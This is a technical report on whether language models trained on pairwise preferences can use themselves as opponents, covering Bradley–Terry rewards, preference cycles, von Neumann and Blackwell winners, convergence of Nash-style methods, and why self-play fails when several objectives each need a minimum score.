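# Self-play and adversarial training in preference alignment with several objectives

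## Preference training as a game between language models

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers adjust it towards the responses that people prefer. The training data are pairwise comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a verdict on which response is better. A human annotator or an AI judge, which is a second language model, gives the verdict. One line of research treats this stage as a game in which a model earns reward whenever its response wins a comparison against an opponent's. Using the model as its own opponent, known as self-play, takes the fewest resources and has been proven sufficient for a single criterion of quality. The proof does not hold when a response has to satisfy several criteria together, and it is unclear whether the model then needs a separately trained opponent.

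### From comparisons to a score

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers call all later training post-training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three kinds. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer in the right format, reinforcement learning improves it on tasks where a program can verify the answer, and preference training covers qualities that no program can verify, such as tone, tact and style.

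Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of preference training, starts from a model that already follows instructions. Developers collect comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to this data. The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The instruction-following model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable.

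The link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers y to y′. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, so each pair adds a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, because both depend only on the gaps between scores.

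The reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and a model that optimises it too hard ends up with high scores and poor responses. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's distribution over responses departs from that of the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. ("Policy" is the field's word for a language model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.)

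In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the score with a preference function, a model trained to take both responses as input and return P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. A language model prompted to choose the better of two answers can serve as a preference function without further training. The only condition is that the probability of preferring y to y′ and the probability of preferring y′ to y add up to one, so if people prefer y 70% of the time, they prefer y′ 30% of the time.

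Every Bradley–Terry reward defines a preference function, but many preference functions cannot be derived from any reward. Munos and colleagues also prove that when a Bradley–Terry reward is fitted to such preferences, its scores depend on which responses are in the training data. This is a problem in practice because the policy's responses change as it trains. A preference function is much less affected because it takes both responses as input and doesn't have to score one against an implicit population of responses.

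### A cycle that no score can represent

Three annotators might rank three responses, A, B and C, from best to worst. The first ranks them C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each annotator is perfectly consistent. If an annotator is drawn at random for each comparison, A beats B two times in three, because the first and third annotators prefer A. B beats C and C beats A equally often.

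Preferences that form a cycle like this are intransitive. A reward model would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), and no three numbers satisfy that. If developers fit a Bradley–Terry model anyway, with each pair equally common in the data, it gives all three responses the same score and predicts even odds for each pair, although the annotators split two to one. Any small imbalance in the data then determines which response scores highest, and the optimised policy nearly always gives that response. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this kind of tie-breaking arbitrary, which seems fair.

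A policy can do better by mixing its answers. Suppose it gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and a rival always answers A. The policy wins half the time when it also answers A, one time in three when it answers B, and two times in three when it answers C, which averages to exactly one half. The average is the same against a rival that always answers B or always answers C, and so against any mix of the three. No rival beats this policy on average, whereas a policy that always answers A loses two times in three to one that always answers C.

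For one objective, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy is a von Neumann winner (the literature also uses "minimax winner" and "Nash policy"). With π for the learner and π′ for the opponent, it is the solution of

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the preference function averaged over prompts and over the responses that the two policies give. This is a two-player game in which the payoffs always add up to one. Swamy and colleagues note that a solution always exists, and that where some reward does explain the preferences, it coincides with the best policy under that reward.

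The mixture also changes less than the top-scoring response when the population changes slightly. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of people each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent. The first group prefers A to B, the second B to C, and the third C to A. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, B has the highest Bradley–Terry score, and a policy that maximises the score always answers B. If the first group's share rises to slightly above a third, with the other two still equal, the best policy switches to always answering A. The von Neumann winner for the original shares answers A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%, and these probabilities change only slightly when the shares do. No policy can satisfy everyone, but with this mixture no group always gets the response it likes less.

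### Who plays the opponent

The simplest opponent is a frozen model, such as the reference policy. In the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that training this way produces a policy that does well against that opponent but guarantees nothing against stronger ones.

In self-play, the learner competes against itself or its earlier versions. The method of Swamy and colleagues samples several responses to the same prompt from the current policy, uses a preference function to compare every pair, and rewards each response with the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four responses, one that beats two of the other three gets 2/3. Ordinary reinforcement learning then updates the policy using these rewards. For the opponent, Munos and colleagues use either a blend of the current policy with the initial one or a running average of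 past versions. This still counts as self-play, because the opponent is built from the learner's own history and is never trained to beat the learner.

A trained adversary, by contrast, is a separate model that does receive such updates and is rewarded for making the learner do badly. It can search for rival responses that the learner would never produce. But both models have to fit in memory, which is difficult at the size of current language models, and joint training is notoriously unstable because every update to one model changes the problem the other is solving. Swamy and colleagues suspect that these difficulties explain why two-policy methods have seen so little practical use. They also prove that with one objective the second model is unnecessary, because the game is symmetric.

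### Several objectives

Most people want more than one thing from a response, such as for it to be both helpful and harmless, or to follow each of six instructions in the prompt. Let m be the number of objectives and P^k(π ≻ π′) the probability that π's response beats π′'s on objective k. The objectives can differ between prompts. In *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each prompt comes with its own checklist, each item is an objective, and the AI judge returns one number per item.

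Most work on multi-objective training combines these numbers into one, according to the review of the field in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). This is called scalarisation, and its simplest form is a weighted sum with fixed weights w₁ to w_m that add up to one. When applied to preference functions, the sum Σ w_k P^k is itself a preference function, because its values for the two orderings of any pair of responses still add up to one. The game therefore has a single objective again, and the guarantee for self-play applies unchanged.

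Fixed weights have problems too. Somebody has to pick them, and scalarisation can create cycles. If the three annotators in the earlier example were instead three objectives, say helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, each ranking A, B and C without contradiction, then equal weights would produce the same two-to-one cycle. This can happen when verdicts are added up, but not when reward scores are, because a sum of scores is still a score. Fixed weights can also leave out good options. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) recalls a standard result of optimisation theory that trying every set of weights can still miss some of the best available trade-offs, namely those where the set of achievable outcomes curves inwards.

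A second treatment leaves the choice of weights to the user. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train one model to serve a range of trade-offs, with the weights written into the prompt as an instruction to be, for example, 80% harmless and 20% helpful. The aim is to cover the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Older methods train a separate model for every set of weights, or train one expert per objective and blend the experts on request. In all of these methods, the user still supplies a definite set of weights, so each request is a scalarised problem. Serving every request well with one model is the hard part.

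The third treatment sets a floor that every objective must reach. In one version, the method in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises preference on a primary objective while it holds the secondary ones above a threshold. Zhang and colleagues treat all objectives alike and ask for a policy π with

P^k(π ≻ π′) ≥ p for every objective k and every opponent π′

No policy π can guarantee more than p = 1/2, because one possible opponent is π itself, against which it ties on every objective. Guaranteeing even 1/2 on all objectives at once may be impossible. The policy that comes closest to the target against its worst opponent is called a Blackwell winner, after David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs in the 1950s.

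An average win rate lets a policy offset a poor result on one objective with a strong result on another, but a floor on each objective does not. Suppose a policy wins 90% of comparisons against a rival on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness. With equal weights, it averages 55% and counts as the better policy. With a floor of 50%, it fails on harmlessness, however large its lead on helpfulness.

Whether a trained adversary is needed is an open question mainly under this third treatment. With fixed weights, the one-objective proof shows in principle that self-play is enough. With a range of trade-offs, the difficulty is choosing which weights to train on, which may not involve a rival policy at all. With a floor, an opponent can target whichever objective the learner serves worst, and the minimax theorem behind the self-play proof no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "seemingly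 indicating that adversarial training may be necessary", but they go on to propose a method that trains no opponent.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Papers in this area use the word "adversarial" for at least three different things, and their results are easy to misread as a consequence. Two of the three appear side by side in the game that Zhang and colleagues set up:

max over π of min over w of min over π′ of E_x[ Σ_k w_k(x) P^k(π ≻ π′ | x) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) ]

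Here E_x is an average over prompts and π_ref is the reference policy. The opponent π′ generates responses to the same prompts as the learner. A penalty of strength β applies to differences between π′ and π_ref, so a very large β keeps the two nearly identical and a small β allows them to differ widely. A trained adversary, in the sense used above, would be a separate model serving as π′.

A weight adversary sets the weights w, shifting weight to whichever objective the learner performs worst on. In this formula, the worst case for a given prompt puts all the weight on one objective, so finding it requires comparing m numbers and no second language model. Lee and colleagues use a weight adversary without an opponent that writes responses. Their objectives are reward scores, and during training their procedure raises the probability of sampling the trade-offs with the lowest weighted reward.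 The word "adversarial" in the paper's title is accurate, but the paper's results can't show whether a model needs an opponent that writes responses.

The remaining kind is an attacker that writes difficult prompts, such as requests worded to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. It changes the question x, whereas an opponent in the preference game changes the competing answer y′. Cai and colleagues describe safety work of this kind, in which some projects train an attacker and a defender as separate models and others have a single model alternate between the roles. "Self-play" can therefore mean that a model attacks itself with prompts or that it competes with its own answers, and success at one is weak evidence about the other.

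In this game, a language model must come as close as possible to winning a share p of comparisons on each of m objectives, against every opponent the KL penalty allows. When is it enough to train the model against itself, and when must developers train a separate model to write the rival responses?

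## Theory for one objective: why a model can serve as its own opponent

Swamy and colleagues prove that self-play is enough for one objective. They start with two separate learners, a set-up that game theorists have understood since the 1990s, and show that the second learner never differs from the first.

### The winner as an equilibrium

Let the margin of π over π′ be M(π, π′) = 2P(π ≻ π′) − 1, which is 1 if π always wins, 0 if the two policies win equally often, and −1 if π always loses. One player picks π and earns M(π, π′), and the other picks π′ and earns −M(π, π′), so the game is zero-sum. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

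Swapping the two policies flips the sign of the margin: M(π, π′) = −M(π′, π). This property, called antisymmetry, makes the value of the game zero. Let v be the best margin that the first player can guarantee. The second player faces the same game with the roles swapped, so it can also guarantee v, which holds the first player to −v. By the minimax theorem, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold it, so v = −v and v is zero. A policy that guarantees a margin of zero is called a von Neumann winner.

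Both players can use the same equilibrium policy. If (π, π′) is an equilibrium, antisymmetry makes (π′, π) one too. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other, so (π, π) is also an equilibrium.

### Learning without regret

The classical method is to let two learners play each other for many rounds. In round t a learner commits to a policy π_t and then receives a loss function ℓ_t, which gives the loss that any policy would have had in that round. Its regret after T rounds is

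Reg(T) = Σ_t ℓ_t(π_t) − min over π of Σ_t ℓ_t(π)

or the learner's total loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm is "no-regret" if Reg(T)/T goes to zero for every possible sequence of losses, including one that an enemy chooses. In rock-paper-scissors against someone who plays rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each, the best single policy is always to play paper. A no-regret learner ends up doing about as well per round without knowing those frequencies in advance.

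Hedge is a simple no-regret algorithm. Applied to preferences, it starts with equal probabilities and then updates them by

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × win rate of y against π_t)

where η is the step size and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. Responses that do well against the current policy become more probable. Freund and Schapire showed in the 1990s that when both players in a zero-sum game use no-regret algorithms, the averages of their policies approach an equilibrium.

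### Why the second learner is redundant

Now give both players the same algorithm and the same starting policy, and write π_t and π′_t for their policies in round t.

1. The first learner's loss for a policy π is −M(π, π′_t), the negative of its margin over the second learner. The second learner's loss for π is M(π_t, π).
2. In the first round π_1 = π′_1. Antisymmetry turns the second learner's loss, M(π_1, π), into −M(π, π_1). Since the starting policies are equal, this is −M(π, π′_1), the first learner's loss.
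3. The same algorithm with the same policy and the same losses produces the same next policy, so π_2 = π′_2. Step 2 then applies to the second round, and to every round after it. If the algorithm uses random numbers, both learners can share them.
4. The second learner is therefore a copy of the first. Developers can delete it and let the first play against its own current policy.

It remains to show that the surviving learner finds the winner. A policy ties with itself, so M(π_t, π_t) = 0 and the learner's loss is zero in every round. Its regret is then simply the total margin by which the best fixed rival would have beaten it:

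Reg(T) = max over π of Σ_t M(π, π_t) = T × max over π of M(π, π̄)

Here π̄ is the average policy, which picks one of π_1 to π_T at random and uses it to answer. The second equality holds because the margin against a random pick is the average of the margins. Dividing by T shows that no rival beats π̄ by more than Reg(T)/T.

Swamy and colleagues give the error as 2Reg(T)/T because they add both players' shortfalls. For Hedge with N possible responses to a prompt, their bound on this error is 8√(log N / T). With three responses and 7,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.1, so no rival wins more than 52.5% of comparisons. Because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm, ten times as many rounds would give the same bound for about 59,000 responses.

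This version of the theorem assumes the learner receives the win rate of every response in every round, which is impractical for a language model. Swamy and colleagues extend it to a learner that gets one comparison per round, between two responses drawn from its current policy. The error still shrinks roughly as 1/√T, provided the set of responses is finite and the learner occasionally tries each one. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the same rate to games with several identical opponents.

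### Two rounds on a cycle

In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, and the von Neumann winner mixes all three equally. Suppose the learner starts with A at 60% and B and C at 20% each, and uses Hedge's update with η = 6, which is large enough to make the movement visible.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Win rate against it | 50.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
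| Policy after round 1 | 58.1% | 13.0% | 28.9% |
| Win rate against it | 47.3% | 45.1% | 57.5% |
| Policy after round 2 | 47.4% | 9.3% | 43.4% |

C has the highest win rate in the first round because it beats A, the starting policy's most common answer. Its unnormalised weight is 0.2 × exp(6 × 0.567), compared with 0.6 × exp(6 × 0.5) for A and 0.2 × exp(6 × 0.433) for B. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives the third row. In the second round, A's win rate falls below 50% because the policy now answers C more often.

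The learner's updates are a sensible response to its own weaknesses, but they move it away from the winner. The KL divergence between the winner and the policy rises from 0.145 to 0.177 after one round and 0.222 after two. On this cycle the winner ties with every policy, so the win rates don't favour moving towards it.

### What reward-based training misses

Fitting a reward avoids this circling but can miss the von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues prove this with a cycle in which A beats B 70% of the time, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The only von Neumann winner here answers A and B five times in twelve each, and C two times in twelve.

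B wins 65% of its comparisons with the other two responses, more than A or C, so a Bradley–Terry reward scores it highest. A policy that maximises this reward always answers B and loses to A 70% of the time. A KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy spreads the probability out, but A remains less likely than B at any penalty strength, whereas the winner gives them equal probability. The published proof gives the fitted scores for A, B and C as 0, 1 and 0. Solving the fit exactly, with each pair equally common, gives about −0.42, 0.42 and 0 instead, but A is still less likely than B at any penalty strength.

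Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model. It still assumes a reward, because it scores each response by how much its probability has grown relative to the reference policy. The winner makes A and B each 2.5 times as likely as C, so with a uniform reference, DPO's formula predicts that both tend to beat C. The prediction is right for B but wrong for A, and under DPO's logarithmic loss, the wrong prediction increases the loss more than the right one reduces it. The uniform policy, which predicts even odds for every pair, has a lower loss, so the winner cannot be DPO's optimum.

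These results concern a single fit to a fixed set of preferences. Swamy and colleagues note that reward-based training and DPO may find the winner on average if developers keep collecting comparisons from the current policy and refit often enough. Repeated refitting resembles self-play, which also uses a reward that changes each round.

Swamy and colleagues prove that self-play can converge faster when one of a finite set of N candidates clearly wins. If that candidate beats all the others by a margin of at least Δ, and the margins among the others are no larger than Δ, Hedge's error shrinks roughly as N log T / (ΔT), which is eventually much faster than 1/√T. This holds even if the losing candidates form a cycle among themselves. The best candidate has the lowest loss in every round, so the probability of the others decays exponentially and regret soon stops growing. However, the bound depends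 on N directly instead of through its logarithm. Since a language model can give an astronomical number of responses, I would not read this as a prediction about training speed; it mainly shows that self-play is not wasteful in small problems with a clear winner.

### The average and the last policy

The self-play theorem covers π̄, the average of every policy from the first round to the last. Developers normally deploy the last policy, which can be easier to beat than the average when preferences form a cycle. If the calculation in the table continues, C becomes the most likely response after round 3, B after round 7, and A again after round 13, when C's probability is below 1%. After round 10, the policy answers B 86% of the time, and a rival that always answers A would beat it in 63% of comparisons. No rival beats the average of the first 13 policies in more than 52% of comparisons. A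 smaller step size slows the outward drift and makes the average more accurate, but the policy still cycles through the responses.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, distinguish average-iterate convergence, in which the average of the policies approaches an equilibrium, from last-iterate convergence, in which the policies themselves approach one. Deploying the average means storing every version of the model and picking one at random for each answer. Averaging the versions' parameters into one network is not a substitute, because that network's output is generally not the average of the versions' outputs.

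### Making the last policy converge

The earliest repair for language models changes the game. In Nash learning from human feedback, the approach that Munos and colleagues introduced, both players pay a KL penalty for departing from the reference policy:

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Swapping the players still turns a payoff of p into 1 − p, so one learner is still enough. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique and adds a pull toward it that the plain game lacks. In Nash-MD, the opponent is a blended policy with probabilities proportional to π_t^(1−ηβ) × π_ref^(ηβ), and each update starts from that blend. Each round multiplies the KL divergence from the equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ and adds an error of at most 2η². With a step size that falls over time, the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This bound shrinks slowly when the penalty is weak. At β =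 0.1, it takes about 8,000 rounds to reach 0.1.

The last policy now converges, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) point out in *COMAL* that this policy no longer wins at least half its comparisons against every rival. On the cycle above, with the 60/20/20 starting policy as the reference and β = 0.1, the equilibrium policy answers A about 47% of the time, B 17% and C 35%, and a rival that always answers C beats it 55% of the time. By the payoff formula, a rival's win rate can exceed one half by at most β times its KL divergence from the reference minus the equilibrium policy's, so only rivals with a larger divergence can win more than half their comparisons.

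Wang and colleagues remove this bias by moving the reference policy, which they call the magnet. Their method solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new magnet, and repeats. Each move brings the policy strictly closer to the set of von Neumann winners, and the sequence converges to a winner of the original game. In the example, the first move cuts the KL divergence from the winner from 0.145 to about 0.08, whereas the plain update increased it. In practice it is hard to tell when a penalised game has been solved, so they move the magnet after a fixed number of updates.

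COMAL has the same two-level structure and also converges to an exact winner of the original game. Liu and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the winner never rises at any penalty strength, and that approximate solutions of each penalised game suffice if they make enough progress. They present this tolerance as an advance on Wang and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues also analyse approximate solutions. In both papers, the fast "linear" convergence, in which each update shrinks the error by a constant factor, applies within each penalised game. Reaching the original game's winner takes longer. Liu and colleagues put the number of updates needed for an error of ε at roughly 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many updates.

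Optimistic updates keep the original game and need no magnet. They replace the latest win rate in Hedge's exponent with twice the latest win rate minus the previous one. This extrapolates the most recent change, which counteracts the outward drift on a cycle. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that the error of the average policy then shrinks as 1/T instead of 1/√T, and that the last policy converges linearly to the von Neumann winner if that winner is unique. They also observe that developers often train for about three rounds, which is few enough that they can deploy the average policy directly. After three rounds, however, the guarantee is uninformative, because even with only three possible responses and a uniform start, the bound on the gap is about 1.4, and the gap can never exceed 1.

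Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, drop the condition that the winner is unique. They require instead that some winner gives every possible response a positive probability, and they prove that the last policy converges linearly to such a winner after a "burn-in" period. Their bound on the burn-in contains the factor 1/ε⁶, where ε is the smallest probability that this winner gives any response, so the factor is a trillion when ε is 1%. They also cite a 2024 result by Cai and colleagues that the last policy of such methods can converge arbitrarily slowly even with two actions per player.

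The condition fits language models poorly. A model gives at least a tiny probability to every string of text, including gibberish that loses to any sensible answer, and a von Neumann winner would never produce such gibberish. COMAL's proof has the same problem, because it assumes the winner can produce every response the initial policy can. The theorems suit a short list of competitive answers much better than everything a model can output.

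Exact convergence may not be the right goal. Munos and colleagues add the penalty partly because a learned preference function is most accurate near the policy that produced its training data, and partly to keep the model close to one that developers know to be safe. If a method moves the reference policy away from where the preference function is most accurate, the winner it finds will reflect that function's mistakes.

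### What the proof assumes

The self-play theorem relies on four properties of the game. The first is a single preference function that gives one number for each pair of policies. Setting a minimum for each of several objectives removes this property. The second is antisymmetry, which makes the two learners' losses identical. An AI judge that favours the response it reads first violates antisymmetry, but averaging the verdicts from both orders restores it.

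The third is linearity, meaning that the win rate against a mixture of policies must equal the average of the win rates against its parts. The proof uses this to turn a sum over rounds into a statement about π̄. Linearity is not always essential, however. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average win rate with a risk measure that gives extra weight to the opponent's answers against which a response does worst, so the payoffs are no longer linear in the opponent's policy. Self-play still suffices in the paper's KL-penalised game as long as adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk measure. Under that condition, the two players' risk-adjusted payoffs differ only by a constant, which does not change which policy is best.

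The fourth is a convex policy class, meaning that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. Probability tables like the one above meet this condition, but the distributions that a neural network of fixed size can produce generally don't, so the average policy may exist only as a collection of saved models. The theorem also assumes a no-regret algorithm. Hedge qualifies, but nobody has proved that the gradient updates used on large language models do, and Swamy and colleagues treat standard reinforcement learning algorithms as approximations to a no-regret algorithm.

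## Theory for several objectives: why its own copy no longer tests a model

With one objective, anything that raises the opponent's score lowers the learner's, so training an opponent to score well also makes it a harder test. This no longer holds when a policy must reach a minimum score on each of several objectives. Suppose response A always wins on one objective and response B always wins on another. If the learner always answers A and its opponent always answers B, each loses every comparison on one objective, so both fail. Training a copy of the learner to score well therefore no longer trains it to expose the learner's failures.

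### Target sets and the order of play

*An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) studies games that give a player several payoffs at once. With a single payoff, the question is how much the player can guarantee. Lists of payoffs have no single ranking, so Blackwell asked instead whether the player can guarantee that the list falls inside a chosen target set S. In the preference game, the payoffs are the win rates on the m objectives, and a natural target is at least 1/2 on each.

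Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, define two ways to meet a target:

- S is satisfiable if some single policy π puts the payoffs in S against every opponent π′.
- S is response-satisfiable if, for every opponent π′, there is some policy π that puts the payoffs in S. The choice of π may depend on π′.

For a single payoff and a target of the form "at least c", these conditions are equivalent by the minimax theorem, so the player loses nothing by committing first. With two payoffs, the equivalence can fail. In a counterexample from Abernethy and colleagues, each player picks a number between 0 and 1, the payoffs are the two numbers, and the target is that they match. A player who sees the other's number can copy it, but no number chosen in advance matches every choice the other player might make.

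Copying also works in the preference game, because a policy ties with itself on every objective. A learner that knows its opponent's policy π′ can play π′ and score 1/2 on all of them, so the target of 1/2 on every objective is response-satisfiable for any preferences. Whether the target is satisfiable depends on the preferences. Self-play cannot show whether it is, because the policy always plays a copy of itself and ties.

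### Two responses and two objectives

Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, use the A-and-B conflict to show that a target can be response-satisfiable without being satisfiable. Objective 1 always prefers A, objective 2 always prefers B, and identical responses tie. Let p now stand for the probability that the learner answers A (earlier it was the target share), and let q be the same probability for the opponent. On objective 1 the learner wins whenever it answers A and the opponent answers B, and it wins half of the ties:

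P¹(π ≻ π′) = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (1 + p − q)/2

On objective 2 the learner scores (1 − p + q)/2. The lower of the two scores is

(1 − |p − q|)/2

If the learner commits first, the opponent picks the q furthest from p. A learner with p = 0.2 faces q = 1 and scores 0.1 on objective 1. The learner's best choice is p = 1/2, which keeps q within 1/2 of p and guarantees a score of 1/4. If the opponent commits first, the learner sets p = q and scores 1/2, so the value of the game depends on who commits first.

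*Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) attributes this kind of gap to the shape of the payoff. Stated for win rates instead of losses, the minimax theorem requires that the learner score no higher against a mixture of two policies than it does on average against the two separately. The worst-objective score violates this condition. Against a learner with p = 1/2, "always A" and "always B" each hold the score to 1/4. An opponent that flips a coin between them plays the learner's own policy, and the score rises to 1/2.

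Every policy scores 1/2 on both objectives against its own copy. Every policy is also a best response to itself, because any move away from p = q lowers one of the two scores. For example, a learner that always answers B ties with its copy, and answering A even occasionally would lower its score on objective 2. Self-play therefore does not push it to change, although a rival that always answers A would beat it in every comparison on objective 1. Earlier versions of the learner are no better as opponents, since they also always answered B.

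Self-play updates usually reward individual responses. To see what those rewards would do, suppose the learner answers A 20% of the time. Against this policy, A wins 90% of comparisons on objective 1 and 10% on objective 2, while B wins 40% and 60%.

| Comparison that sets the reward | Reward for A | Reward for B | Effect on A's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own copy, average over both objectives | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
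| Own copy, each response's worse objective | 0.1 | 0.4 | Falls |
| Rival that always answers A, objective 1 only | 0.5 | 0 | Rises |

Averaging the objectives does not change the policy on average at any p, so the policy stays where it started apart from sampling noise. Rewarding each response by its worse objective favours whichever response is already more common and drives the learner towards "always B". Only the comparison with the most damaging rival moves the policy towards the even mixture.

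Adding an adversary that chooses the objective weights would not fix self-play here, because the learner does equally well on both objectives against its own copy. Self-play lacks information about rival responses, and reweighting the objectives cannot provide it.

### The minimax theorem returns without the symmetry

The derivation in this section is original to this report and requires only the classical minimax theorem. It shows that the failure described above depends on what the opponent is allowed to mix.

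1. Fix the learner's policy and an objective. The win rate is then linear in the opponent's policy, so some single response y′ is as damaging as any mixture. The worst case is a pair (k, y′), consisting of an objective and a rival response.
2. Let an adversary choose such pairs at random, with probability ρ(k, y′). The learner's expected score is Σ ρ(k, y′) P^k(π ≻ y′), which is linear in π and linear in ρ.
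3. This is an ordinary zero-sum game with one payoff, so the minimax theorem applies. For any finite set of responses, both orders of play give the same value, namely the best worst-objective score that the learner can guarantee.

In the example, the adversary's best mixture is (objective 1, A) half the time and (objective 2, B) the other half. If the learner answers A, it ties in the first case and loses in the second, for an average of 1/4. If it answers B, it loses in the first case and ties in the second, again averaging 1/4. No learner policy can score more than 1/4 against this mixture, and an even mixture of A and B guarantees the learner 1/4, so the order of play no longer matters.

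The adversary succeeds by pairing each response with the objective on which it lowers the learner's score. If it drew the response and the objective independently, the learner could copy its distribution over responses and score 1/2 again. The learner can also do this against an ordinary opponent policy, because such a policy uses the same q for both objectives.

With N responses and m objectives, the learner has N options and the adversary has mN, because the adversary chooses both a response and an objective. The players cannot swap roles, since a learner cannot choose "response A, judged on objective 1". They therefore cannot meet the one-objective proof's requirement that both start from the same policy.

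The older method with two different players still works. In each round, the second player can find the worst pair for the learner's current policy, so it doesn't have to learn. If the learner uses a no-regret algorithm such as Hedge, its average policy guarantees a worst-objective score within Reg(T)/T of the best possible.

That best possible score can be low. Each objective has its own von Neumann winner, and a learner that plays each winner with probability 1/m scores at least 1/(2m) on every objective. For some preferences, no learner can guarantee more. Suppose there are m responses and objective k always prefers response k to the rest. If the rival always gives the response that the learner gives least often, and the matching objective is used to judge, the learner scores at most 1/(2m). With a checklist of six such items, the best guarantee is 1/12, or about 8%, whereas a learner that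 could see its opponent's policy first would still score 1/2. This is an extreme case of a problem that worries Zhang and colleagues, who note that choosing both the criterion and the rival adversarially could make all policies look bad.

### The Blackwell winner

Bhatia and colleagues introduced the Blackwell winner for cases in which no policy reaches the target. Formally, it is a solution of

min over π of max over π′ of dist(P(π ≻ π′), S)

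where P(π ≻ π′) is the list of win rates and dist is the distance to the nearest point of S. With one objective and a target of at least 1/2, this is the von Neumann winner, which always reaches the target. With a floor of 1/2 on every objective, and the largest single shortfall as the distance, the Blackwell winner is the policy with the best guaranteed score on its worst objective. In the example it answers A and B equally often and falls short by 1/4.

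The target set can express other trade-offs. For a self-driving car judged on comfort and speed, Bhatia and colleagues describe one target that requires approval from 40% of people on each, and another that requires at least 30% on each and 90% in total. Somebody still has to choose the set, and Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether that choice can be automated.

Their Proposition 1 shows that, for any weights w, the weighted game's von Neumann winner is a Blackwell winner for the target "weighted average of at least 1/2". The new definition therefore covers scalarisation as a special case. The reverse fails in the example with the same two responses. The weighted winner always answers A if objective 1 has more than half the weight, and always answers B if it has less. At exactly equal weights, every policy ties with every other, so all of them are winners. No weighting singles out the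 even mixture, which is the only Blackwell winner.

By their Theorem 3, the worst-case distance is a convex function of the policy whenever S is convex and the distance comes from one of the standard norms. This holds because, for a fixed opponent, the win rates change linearly with π and the distance from a point to a convex set is a convex function, and taking the maximum over opponents preserves convexity. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so a descent method can't get stuck at a worse policy. In the example, the distance is max(p, 1 − p)/2, which falls linearly from 1/2 at p = 0 and p = 1 to 1/4 at p = 1/2. The self-play score on the same problem is 1/2 at every p, so it gives a solver no slope to follow.

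The solution also tolerates errors in the measured preferences. If distance is measured as the largest shortfall and every estimated win probability is within two percentage points of the truth, the policy computed from the estimates has a worst-case shortfall at most four percentage points above the lowest achievable.

Theorem 3 treats a policy as a table with one probability per response. Developers adjust the parameters of a neural network instead, and the distance is generally not convex in those parameters. The table also has to be short, because for d responses and m objectives, Bhatia and colleagues need roughly d²m/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the best shortfall. They prove that no method can do much better for the target of 1/2. Their driving study had five policies to mix, but a language model has far too many possible responses for such a table.

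### Averages over repeated play

Blackwell extended the minimax theorem to several objectives by letting the players repeat the game and studying the average payoff, rather than by using distance. A target set is approachable if a learner who sees the opponent's past moves can bring its average payoff arbitrarily close to the set, whatever the opponent does. As Abernethy and colleagues state the theorem, a closed convex set is approachable exactly when it is response-satisfiable. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) gives the rate: after T rounds, the distance from the average to the set is of order 1/√T. Since copying makes the target of 1/2 response-satisfiable in every preference game, a learner can average 1/2 on every objective in the long run, however badly the objectives conflict.

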